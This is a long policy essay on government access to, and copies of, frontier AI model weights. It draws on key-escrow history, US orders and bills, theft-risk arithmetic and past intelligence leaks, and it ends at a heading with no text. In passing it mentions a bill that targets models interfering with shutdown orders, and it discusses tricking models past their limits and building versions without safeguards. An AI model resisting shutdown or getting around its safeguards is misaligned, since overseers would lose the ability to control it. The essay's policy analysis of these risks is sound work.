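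Both companies had reasons to describe their arrangements as they did. OpenAI was answering people who feared that the military would use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so it stressed how much control it kept. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and wanted to show that it couldn't interfere with military operations. Both accounts could be true, since the two companies may have agreed to different terms.

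The label followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on some military uses. The courts have not settled the matter. *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a ruling for the company in August, but a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. A developer deciding whether to hand over its weights "voluntarily" would have this dispute in mind.

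Outside the classified networks, governments mostly use hosted models. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes the lab's "own instance" of ChatGPT, set up for sensitive but unclassified questions. It runs in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's cloud. An agency can thus have a private version of a model, with its questions kept apart from everyone else's, without having a copy of the weights that it could move elsewhere.

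### Thirty days before release

Governments also test models before the public can use them. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST "receive access to major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude before release. Testers can learn a great deal without the weights, by giving a model tasks over a connection and reading its answers. No public statement shows that either institute has received the weights of a closed model.

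Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack. Before sharing such a model with other trusted partners, a developer may choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under conditions that cover security, intellectual property and permitted use. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

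A developer can enforce a 30-day limit on a connection by closing it on the thirty-first day, but if it has sent the weights, somebody in the government has to delete them and the developer has to trust that no copy remains. The order has no rule on deleting or returning a model. The detailed terms might include one, but the administration hasn't published them. It finalised the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unreleased on 10 September. Conner (2026) found the same a month later in *The Many Open Questions*.

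People who had attended White House briefings or heard about them told Axios some of what was said. During the 30 days, the models "would be stored in high-security environments", according to Axios' *Scoop*, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. The government reportedly encouraged companies to share nearly finished models and excluded open models from the programme.

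It is still unknown whether weights leave the developer's possession under the framework. "Stored" suggests that a file moves onto government machines, but the word comes from a journalist's paraphrase of what unnamed people remembered from a briefing. The description would also fit a secure data centre belonging to the developer, and access logs make sense in either place.

It is also unclear whether other governments could get early access as trusted partners, or whether the framework stops a developer from sharing a model with them directly.

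### How the NSA lost a model

Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He didn't name the models it already used or say whether any developer had let it use an unreleased one. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. Analysts were reportedly testing the defences of American military networks and judging how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

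Two months earlier, in June, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company had to pull back its most advanced models. Some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose Mythos 5, the newest version, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, also lost access. An American official said the red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, which had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

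The order to Anthropic disrupted work at the NSA, probably unintentionally. If the NSA had stored a working copy of Mythos 5, it would still have had the model after the order, and the administration would have had to tell the agency itself to stop using it. Because the NSA had only access, it could use the model only while Anthropic was able and allowed to provide it.

One of Defense One's two unnamed sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The public reports don't say whether that meant a separate contract or a copy already installed on a classified network, of the kind Anthropic told the court it couldn't switch off.

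### Why officials want closer access

Most of the reasons officials give for wanting these models concern using them rather than owning them. Scientists at Los Alamos want to study how plutonium ages and to check that warheads still work without test explosions, which the United States last carried out in 1992. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its director, Thom Mason, argued that more complex threats require new technology. The Pentagon wants commanders to understand events and decide faster than an enemy.

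A presidential directive issued three days after the executive order told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff without delay. It also encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, which is the same reason the Pentagon gives for signing with eight companies.

The case for access before release is mainly about hacking. If a new model can find unknown flaws in software, the government wants time to repair its own systems and warn hospitals, banks and utilities before attackers can use the model. In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the companies against them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The June directive had already told agencies to help protect developers' technology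 and data centres, for instance by sharing information and testing security together. The government can give all of this help without having its own copy of the weights.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to bring a model inside government. An agency can't send nuclear weapons data or a list of foreign targets to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on a classified network. But a sealed deployment, in which the agency can use the model but not read its weights, meets that need because users' questions stay on that network.

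An agency needs a working copy if it wants to study or retrain the model by itself, or to keep using it after the developer has refused. Officials haven't publicly asked for either, though losing Mythos 5 gave the NSA a practical reason to want continued access after a refusal. A government that wants only early warning of dangerous models could avoid storing weights. The Congressional Research Service noted that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems might attract attackers.

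### Proposals to make developers hand over a copy

The closest thing to a compulsory deposit is a bill that the U.S. Congress hasn't passed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to give the energy secretary, on request, whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights.

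AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as proposed and not enacted. Under the bill, a developer that refused to comply couldn't legally release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill's programme would also draw up options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization".

Under the bill, the department would need to open and run the weights to test the model, so it would receive a working copy rather than a sealed deposit. Officials might ask for less than the full list, since the bill says only that the materials "may include" weights. But it has no rules on where the department should store them, who could use them or when it should delete them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill doesn't say what would happen to the files then. The Senate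 bill would compel access without any security conditions, whereas the executive order attaches such conditions to access that developers give voluntarily.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, focuses on developers' own security. It would require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from tampering and theft, and government-licensed independent organisations would assess the very largest developers. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a developer wouldn't have to plan for harm from an agency's lawful use of its model.

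Laws elsewhere give regulators ways to inspect models without requiring a standing copy. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through an API or other technical means that can include source code. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and provide technical help, but don't mention depositing weights. The Chinese government has little need for a deposit of models such as Kimi K3, because anyone can download their weights.

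## Which of the cryptographers' premises hold for model weights?

Several people have compared government demands on AI companies to the Clipper chip, though they were mostly objecting to controls in computer chips or to the military's terms for using a model, not to government copies of weights. Their comparisons are still useful because they show how much of the encryption argument depends on a feature that everyone has to accept.

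### Controls built into chips

In August 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a reply to proposals for controls that could disable its processors remotely. Nvidia called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited Clipper as proof, saying researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. That overstates what happened, because Blaze's attack didn't expose anyone's calls.

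Otherwise the comparison is fairly close. A kill switch would be in every processor sold, buyers couldn't remove it, and one stolen secret might work on a great many machines. Nvidia pointed out that its processors also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so someone who stole the secret could do harm well outside AI.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), the bill that Congress has taken furthest, is narrower than the proposals Nvidia attacked. It is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips to China by checking where exported chips are. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that it doesn't require anything that hinders a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip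 Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which periodic inspections of the buyer's premises could be enough, and an inspector can check serial numbers without adding a weakness to the chips.

Another option is for the chip to signal its location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location checks could endanger the systems that depend on the chips. The chip industry's trade association doubted that tracking would work. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If he is right, tracking is possible, but the Center's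 security objection still applies.

The bill would tell the government where processors are, but wouldn't give it the weights of any model running on them. It may soon become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

### The Pentagon's terms for Claude

Clipper came up again in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, Anthropic had put Claude on classified networks in July 2025 under limits that the Pentagon accepted at the time. Anthropic now wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company 72 hours to drop its limits or lose a $200 million contract.

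In *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) placed this ultimatum in a history that begins with Clipper. They argued that changing a product's safety features for one powerful user makes it less safe for everyone. That would have been true of escrow, because everyone's messages would have gone through the same weakened system. It is less clearly true of Claude, since Anthropic could train a more permissive version for the Pentagon and leave the public version unchanged. The Pentagon's version would harm the public only if the Pentagon misused it or someone else obtained it.

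Galligan argued in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* that other people could copy, steal or demand a version of Claude that lacks the usual limits. This comes closest to an argument about government copies, but Galligan's concern was the missing limits rather than who holds the weights. The examples include a setting that changes what the model refuses and access controls that skip logging. A developer could provide either while keeping the weights on its own machines.

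Galligan conceded that a cipher works exactly while a model's limits will only probably hold, and thought this made exceptions for the government more dangerous. It could equally make them less dangerous, because if people can already trick a model into ignoring its limits, an official exception adds less danger than a backdoor adds to a sound cipher. However, training a model to comply would work more reliably than tricking it.

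*The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, used the same history to argue against the export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. It acknowledged an important difference: unlike public mathematics, a model is "a served product with a real chokepoint". The chokepoint exists because customers have to go through whoever runs the model, but an agency with a working copy can run the model itself.

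Nobody appears to have published a full version of the encryption argument applied to government copies of weights.

### A power to shut models down

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Each company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off its users or shut it down. After a serious incident, such as a model interfering with an order to shut it down, the homeland security secretary could order the company to act. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

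Under this bill, the company keeps the switch and the weights. When it receives an order, it must "preserve the model weights", and officials may inspect its premises to check that it has complied. They could also subpoena documents, but no clause requires the company to hand over the weights.

The bill raises a problem for government copies, because a company can shut down only the machines it controls. Anthropic has told a court that it has no kill switch for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. If an agency had a working copy of a dangerous model, shutting the model down everywhere would require the agency's cooperation, and the bill doesn't say how the secretary would get that cooperation.

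### Five premises and four arrangements

The cryptographers assumed that governments wanted a particular kind of access. It would be secret from the owner, cover almost everything and work within hours. It would also be very complex, and governments around the world would want it. These five premises fit the four ways of reaching a model unevenly. (Their warnings about concentrated targets and forward secrecy are separate, because those depend on how likely a theft is and what it would expose.)

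| Premise | Hosted access | Sealed deployment | Working copy | Sealed deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner doesn't know | No | Not about the copy, perhaps about its use | Not about the copy, perhaps about its use or theft | No |
| Everyone has to adopt it | No | No | No | No |
| Access has to be fast | Yes, but the weights don't move | Yes, so the weights stay in use | Yes, so the weights stay in use | No |
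| The system is too complex to secure | No more than for other customers | Partly | Partly | Probably not |
| Other governments want the same | Yes, some already ask | Likely | Likely | Possible |

### Who knows about the copy

Escrow hides each release of a key from the person most likely to notice a false request. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues called audit "a very important safeguard against fraud and error" in business and complained that government specifications required companies to bypass it. An AI developer, by contrast, knows when it delivers model weights in a file of a terabyte or more, or installs servers in an agency's building. An OpenAI representative reportedly brought the weights to Los Alamos, for example. The developer can ask who will use the model, set conditions and refuse if it doesn't like the answers.

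But a developer that knows about a copy on a classified network might never learn who used it, whether someone duplicated it or whether a spy stole it. The agency holding the copy could classify the theft. The White House's unpublished terms for early access might require agencies to report such a loss to the developer.

Ana could suffer if a thief used a stolen model against her bank, but she has no contract with the developer or the agency, and neither has to tell her that the copy exists. The premise of secrecy therefore fails for the developer but largely holds for members of the public like Ana, who can't object to a copy they don't know about.

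### A few developers instead of hundreds of thousands

Police needed escrow to cover nearly all encrypted messages, because a suspect could use a product without it. An agency that wants an AI model doesn't need such broad coverage, because one excellent model is useful even if the agency has no others.

Government copies of model weights would also be on a much smaller scale than key escrow, which would have involved hundreds of billions of keys and hundreds of thousands of software developers. If six developers each gave an agency four models a year, and the agency kept each one for two years, it would have 48 files at a time, or 144 copies if it stored each one at three sites. Only those six companies would have to do anything, and nobody would have to change the software on Ana's phone or the version of the model she uses.

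Abelson and colleagues conceded that companies' own escrow works, and extended the point to "a reasonably well-regulated industry in a single jurisdiction". A few American developers dealing with one American agency would be in a single jurisdiction, but they wouldn't clearly count as reasonably well regulated, since the United States has no general licensing of frontier models and access before release is voluntary.

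Critics accused the cryptographers of assuming one huge central system. The cryptographers replied that the risks came chiefly from what governments wanted, "especially on the scale sought by government". The part of their case that depended on scale doesn't apply to model weights.

### Fast release and constant use

The two-hour limit on releasing keys left little time for checks and, the cryptographers thought, made offline storage impractical. Requests for weights are less hurried, since the June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. The developer also deals with the NSA, rather than having to verify signatures from 17,000 police forces, and staff on both sides can meet and agree terms before any transfer. The 30-day limit might even discourage copying. The weights reached Los Alamos about four months after OpenAI announced the plan. An agency that needed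 that long to prepare a site for each model would miss the 30-day period, whereas a developer could probably provide remote access within days.

Once a model is running, its weights are more exposed than an escrowed key. Clipper's key halves would have stayed in a safe until someone brought a court order, while an agency that uses a model every day has to keep its weights in a processor's memory. It can keep a spare copy offline, but not the one in use. The cryptographers worried that urgent requests would make it impractical to keep keys offline. The same worry applies to sealed deployments and working copies, but because the weights are in constant use.

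Hosted access also needs a fast connection, but the developer already has the weights in memory to serve its other customers. With a sealed deposit, nobody needs the weights until the agreed event. Custodians could take a week to check that a developer had collapsed before combining their parts of the key, and the delay would be a useful safeguard.

### How complicated the system would be

Storing one file at one site involves far fewer connections than linking thousands of police forces to a huge variety of products. A sealed deposit might need only an encrypted disk, a safe and a procedure for opening it.

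Running the file makes the system more complicated. The sealed deployment is probably the most complicated of the four, because it has to let officials use a model without letting them read its weights. It relies on something like confidential computing, and the developer also needs a way to update the model on a network it may not be able to reach. A working copy is simpler because the agency is allowed to read the weights, but the agency has to control its own administrators.

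Even one site can be hard to protect if the attacker is strong enough. *AI Security Priorities* describes securing weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It suggests that very sensitive government settings may need stronger hardware protection than confidential computing provides.

The cryptographers also warned that police access would be harder to test because it is secret. The same problem applies to any system on a classified network, since most outside researchers can't examine it. The government does have skilled testers, and the NSA found problems in every telephone switch it examined. But if the NSA both ran a model and tested how well its weights were protected, outsiders would have to trust the NSA's own findings.

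### Would other governments want their own?

The cryptographers feared that any country where people used a messaging program would demand access to it. With model weights, the danger is that a copy held by the American government might lead Britain, France or India to ask for copies of their own.

Governments want the models. The June 2026 export controls required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call", according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest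 models scorches its hopes*. Brookings counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 national AI projects.

So far, the known foreign requests have been for access to models rather than copies of their weights. In July a European Commission spokesman said the Commission hoped to use Anthropic's Mythos through Project Glasswing and already had access to an OpenAI model for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The immediate grievance was also about losing access, not about the American government having a copy. There is no evidence yet that governments demand copies because another government has one.

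It could still happen, because a customer who has lost access once has a good reason to want something that can't be switched off from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and secure the ability to run models on their own territory. Running a closed model there would require at least a sealed deployment. The US government's early access to new models, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as an exclusive preview, adds to the pressure. If American agencies also kept copies of the weights, a foreign minister could reasonably ask why an ally should depend on remote access.

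A foreign government that wants a copy of a closed American model faces an obstacle that didn't exist for messaging programs. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a small number of companies in two countries make the most capable models. The US government can forbid its companies to export weights, and the June directive shows that it is willing to use such powers. If France demanded a copy as a condition of selling in France, the developer might need the US government's permission to agree. A messaging company under pressure from China couldn't point to a similar restriction. Demands for copies may therefore spread faster than the copies themselves, though the US government could let close allies have them.

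Other governments can also download an open model, but it may not be good enough. American and British government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading American models in July 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might see a smaller gap. A government concerned about hacking would still have a reason to want the closed model.

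Of the five premises, the one about jurisdiction applies best to model weights, but it is a forecast. An agreement with one agency should allow for the possibility that other agencies will ask for the same terms.

### Weights already have custodians

Only Ana and Ben can read their end-to-end encrypted messages, at least while the messages are in transit. Escrow removes that protection by giving a third party the ability to read them.

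A closed model never had such protection. Its developer has the weights from the start, and cloud companies often have them too. According to Amazon Web Services' *Data protection*, when a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in an account that Amazon runs and the developer can't enter. The copy presumably includes the weights, since Amazon couldn't run the model without them. Amazon has a separate account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates. An older version of the documentation called the place where developers uploaded their models an "escrow account", according to a user's answer in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*.

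The biggest difference between the two cases is that key escrow gives an outsider access to messages that no outsider could read before. If a developer and its cloud providers already keep a model in ten places, a government copy would add an eleventh, which might be better or worse guarded than the others but would not be the first to give a third party access.

Existing protection is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal gangs and their own staff, while others have made no public commitment. Ana already depends on companies she can't inspect to keep dangerous models from thieves, so a government copy would extend an existing risk rather than create a new kind.

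Opponents of a government copy can reply that another copy still creates another way to reach the weights. The cryptographers took a similar view in 2015, when their argument also covered social networks, which can already read their users' posts. That case is a closer parallel to model weights than end-to-end encryption is. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues had also warned that giving more people authorised access to business data makes an attack more likely, through technical flaws, mistakes or corruption. That reasoning applies even if someone could already read the data.

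The new path would also be outside the developer's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts, such as watching for suspicious use, cutting off a customer, improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded. The paper is about open weights, which anyone can download, and an agency with vetted staff, its own security rules and legal limits on what it may do is much more accountable than an anonymous stranger. But the developer couldn't tighten the agency's controls if it learned of a new threat.

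A cloud company's copy is partly outside the developer's control too, since Amazon doesn't let developers into its accounts. But the developer has more power over Amazon than over the NSA. It can presumably move its business to another provider or sue for breach of contract, and Amazon would lose customers if it let a model leak. An intelligence agency has no customers to lose and can keep a leak secret. Its government may also punish a developer for disagreeing, as the US government did when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

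*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting a model's weights to the data centre where it was trained and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors could monitor all use of the model. A government site could be one of those locations if it replaced a commercial one, but it would usually be an additional site.

The reply is weakest against hosted access, which creates no new copy, although an intruder might use the model through the agency's connection. It is strongest against a working copy, which the agency's administrators could duplicate without the developer's knowledge. Sealed deployments and sealed deposits fall in between.

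## Does a second copy make theft more likely?

A second copy gives thieves another place to steal a model's weights, so it makes theft more likely unless it is perfectly safe or makes the first copy safer. How much more likely depends on how well the developer and the agency each guard their copies. Outsiders can't measure that, but a calculation with invented numbers shows which facts matter most.

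### Adding two risks

Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights from the developer in a given year, and *g* the chance that someone steals them from the government that year. If the two thefts are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance that neither happens is (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*), so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*).

Suppose *p* is 10% and *g* is 5%. The chance that neither copy is stolen in a year is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the chance of a theft is 14.5%. Over five years at the same yearly risks, the chance rises to about 54%, compared with 41% for the developer's copy alone. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published enough data to estimate either risk.

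An agency might reply that working with the government would make the developer safer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that officials could attack a developer's systems as a foreign spy would, help vet its staff and share intelligence about threats. If this help lowers the developer's risk from *p* to *q*, the total risk, *q* + *g* − *qg*, is less than *p* only when *g*, the risk of theft from the government's copy, is below (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If the developer's risk falls from 10% to 6%, the limit for *g* is about 4.3%.

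| Illustrative case | Developer's yearly risk | Government's yearly risk | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's copy only | 10% | None | 10% | 41% |
| Government copy added | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 54% |
| Government copy added, developer made safer | 6% | 5% | 10.7% | 43% |
| The same, with a safer government copy | 6% | 4% | 9.8% | 40% |
| Developer made safer, no government copy | 6% | None | 6% | 27% |

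The bottom row weakens the agency's reply, because none of this help requires a copy. The agency could also make good security a condition of buying from a developer, one of the schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline. The improvement in security counts as a benefit of the copy only if the developer would not have received or accepted the help without handing over the weights.

The same arithmetic applies when the developer and its cloud providers already keep many copies. Ten copies with a 1% yearly risk each give a total yearly risk of 9.6%. An eleventh copy that is equally safe raises the total to 10.5%, but one with a 5% risk raises it to 14.1%. So how well the new custodian guards its copy matters more than how many copies already exist. Under hosted access, *g* is zero because the government holds no copy.

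### What the two sites have in common

Real thefts are unlikely to be independent. The exact chance of at least one theft is *p* + *g* − *b*, where *b* is the chance that thieves steal both copies in the same year. With the figures above, *b* is 0.5% if the thefts are independent. If every attack that worked on the agency also worked on the developer, *b* would be 5% and the chance of at least one theft would stay at 10%, so the second copy would add no risk. If the two thefts never happened in the same year, that chance would be 15%.

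Shared software makes the thefts more likely to coincide. Both sites might run the model with the same program on the same kind of Nvidia processor, so one unknown flaw could expose both copies. Classified networks use ordinary software too. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's internal classified network suffered outages for at least two days in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence blamed on maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. It doesn't mention a break-in. A shared flaw reduces the risk added by the second copy, but only because the first copy is already exposed to it.

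Shared staff can put both copies at greater risk. If an engineer can enter both the developer's data centre and the agency's, a spy who recruits that engineer has two chances to steal the weights. But an engineer who has passed a government background check may be harder to recruit than a colleague who hasn't.

Moving the file adds a third risk. If deliveries carry a 1% chance of theft each year, the total in the first example rises from 14.5% to 15.4%. An encrypted disk is little use to a thief if the key travels separately. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, requires encrypted disks or similar media for large transfers between secure sites. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance network link against such a state, even with several layers of encryption.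 OpenAI's metal briefcases may therefore have been a sensible choice.

Independence also assumes that the attackers at each site ignore the other one. A spy agency with the resources for only one attempt would choose the easier target. If it chose correctly, its chance of success would be the larger of *p* and *g*, which in the first example is 10% with or without the government's copy. Against such an agency, a government copy adds risk only if it is the easier one to steal. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* similarly says that as the nuclear laboratories' own systems become harder to enter, attackers have more reason to go after less secure partners.

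### Several companies' models in one place

The cryptographers' warning about high-value targets would apply to weights too if one agency collected copies of every leading model.

Suppose six developers each have a 10% yearly risk of theft, and the thefts are independent. The chance of losing all six models in one year is one in a million. If an agency stores copies of all six together, and its store has a 5% yearly risk of theft, that chance rises to at least one in twenty. The agency's copies raise the yearly risk to any one model from 10% to less than 15%, but they make losing all six about 50,000 times as likely.

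How much this matters depends on how much a thief would gain from the extra models. Each extra escrowed key would have opened another person's messages, but six leading AI models can do many of the same things, so a thief who has the best one may not gain much from the other five. An agency could also store each developer's model separately, though its administrators might still be able to reach them all.

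A government site may also attract spies who want its other secrets. CSIS points out that an intruder looking for a company's AI models in a nuclear laboratory's computing systems might also learn something about weapons. But the attack would also be riskier for a foreign state, because the United States might mistake the theft of a commercial model for spying on its nuclear weapons and retaliate. CSIS thinks this danger could deter some attackers while making any attack more likely to escalate. No evidence shows which effect would be stronger.

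### How well developers guard their weights

Most discussions of this subject use RAND's security scale. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five levels by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
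| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest or disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone. Others said no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

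The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some systems and limits how fast data can leave its network. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the drafting of the SL5 standard, gave a slightly lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, saying that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. Both estimates are informed guesses rather than audits, but neither suggests that a developer could reliably stop a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They hope to make it possible to protect against such an attacker by 2028 or 2029.

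Competition may slow this progress. Mitch and colleagues argue that developers racing each other may see security as an expensive delay, especially if they think their rivals aren't paying for it. Former employees have described a lax approach at some leading companies. But developers have also taken precautions as their models improved. OpenAI said it had increased testing of its safeguards and security controls for its Astra model after early results suggested the model might be able to attack well-defended systems by itself.

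Developers have had several security lapses, though none is known to have led to the theft of model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and later the source code of its programming tool. The following month, a group of outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. That incident is the most relevant to government access, because the outsiders used access that the developer had granted to someone else.

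By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. One was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers. The other came from the French company Mistral, which blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the leak apparently came from a copy the developer had given to someone else. University researchers and a business customer don't have an intelligence agency's security, but these cases show that a developer's own security can't protect a copy held elsewhere.

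RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft. Its examples include a stolen laptop that held a government employee's copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel, and backups of Uber's user data stored in a less protected system. Some copies are left over by accident, such as files saved during training or a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted.

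RAND's specialists also worried that even well-protected organisations may give a few people emergency access to all the encryption keys, for instance for legal compliance or law enforcement. This is close to exceptional access. RAND's measures for SL5 rule out any such way of recovering a key, so a developer that gave the government an emergency key to its stored weights would not meet SL5. A separate government copy with its own keys wouldn't break this rule, but it would need equally strong protection.

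### What the US government has lost

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which kept staff records for much of the US government, revealed that hackers had stolen the personnel files of about 4.2 million current and former employees. They also took background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The background-check forms asked about foreign contacts, debts and drug use, so they were valuable to any intelligence service looking for people to recruit or blackmail. American officials suspected China.

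The cryptographers cited this theft in 2015 as a warning about concentrated targets. It is weaker evidence of how the NSA would guard a model, because the records were on unclassified systems. The surveillance records that the FBI lost control of in early 2026 were also on unclassified systems. That November, hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, as *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports. The article cites a source who said that classified systems weren't affected.

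The NSA has also lost its own secrets. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The following April, it released EternalBlue, which broke into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed only a month earlier. Many organisations hadn't installed the fix. In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to 200,000 computers in 150 countries, locking people's files for ransom. It disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

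In June 2017 the NotPetya attack, which both governments blamed on Russia, used the same tool and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to an estimate RAND cites. NotPetya also spread with passwords taken from infected computers, so the NSA's tool did not cause all of the damage. The public still doesn't know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

The CIA's loss is easier to explain. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a set of documents about the agency's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had copied them in 2016 from a classified network that was not connected to the internet. A jury convicted him in 2022. The agency's investigators called its day-to-day security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrators' passwords, and the network had no effective controls on portable drives. The investigators thought he had taken at least 180 gigabytes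 and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. They admitted that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet.

The Vault 7 leak weakens two reasons for thinking that a government copy would be safe: that the network has no internet connection, and that weights are too big to steal unnoticed. An isolated network doesn't stop an employee with a portable drive, and Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, well below the upper estimate of what Schulte copied.

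Some government custodians would not be intelligence agencies. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an update on how it had tightened the security of its tests and what work remained.

### Hacking tools or escrowed keys?

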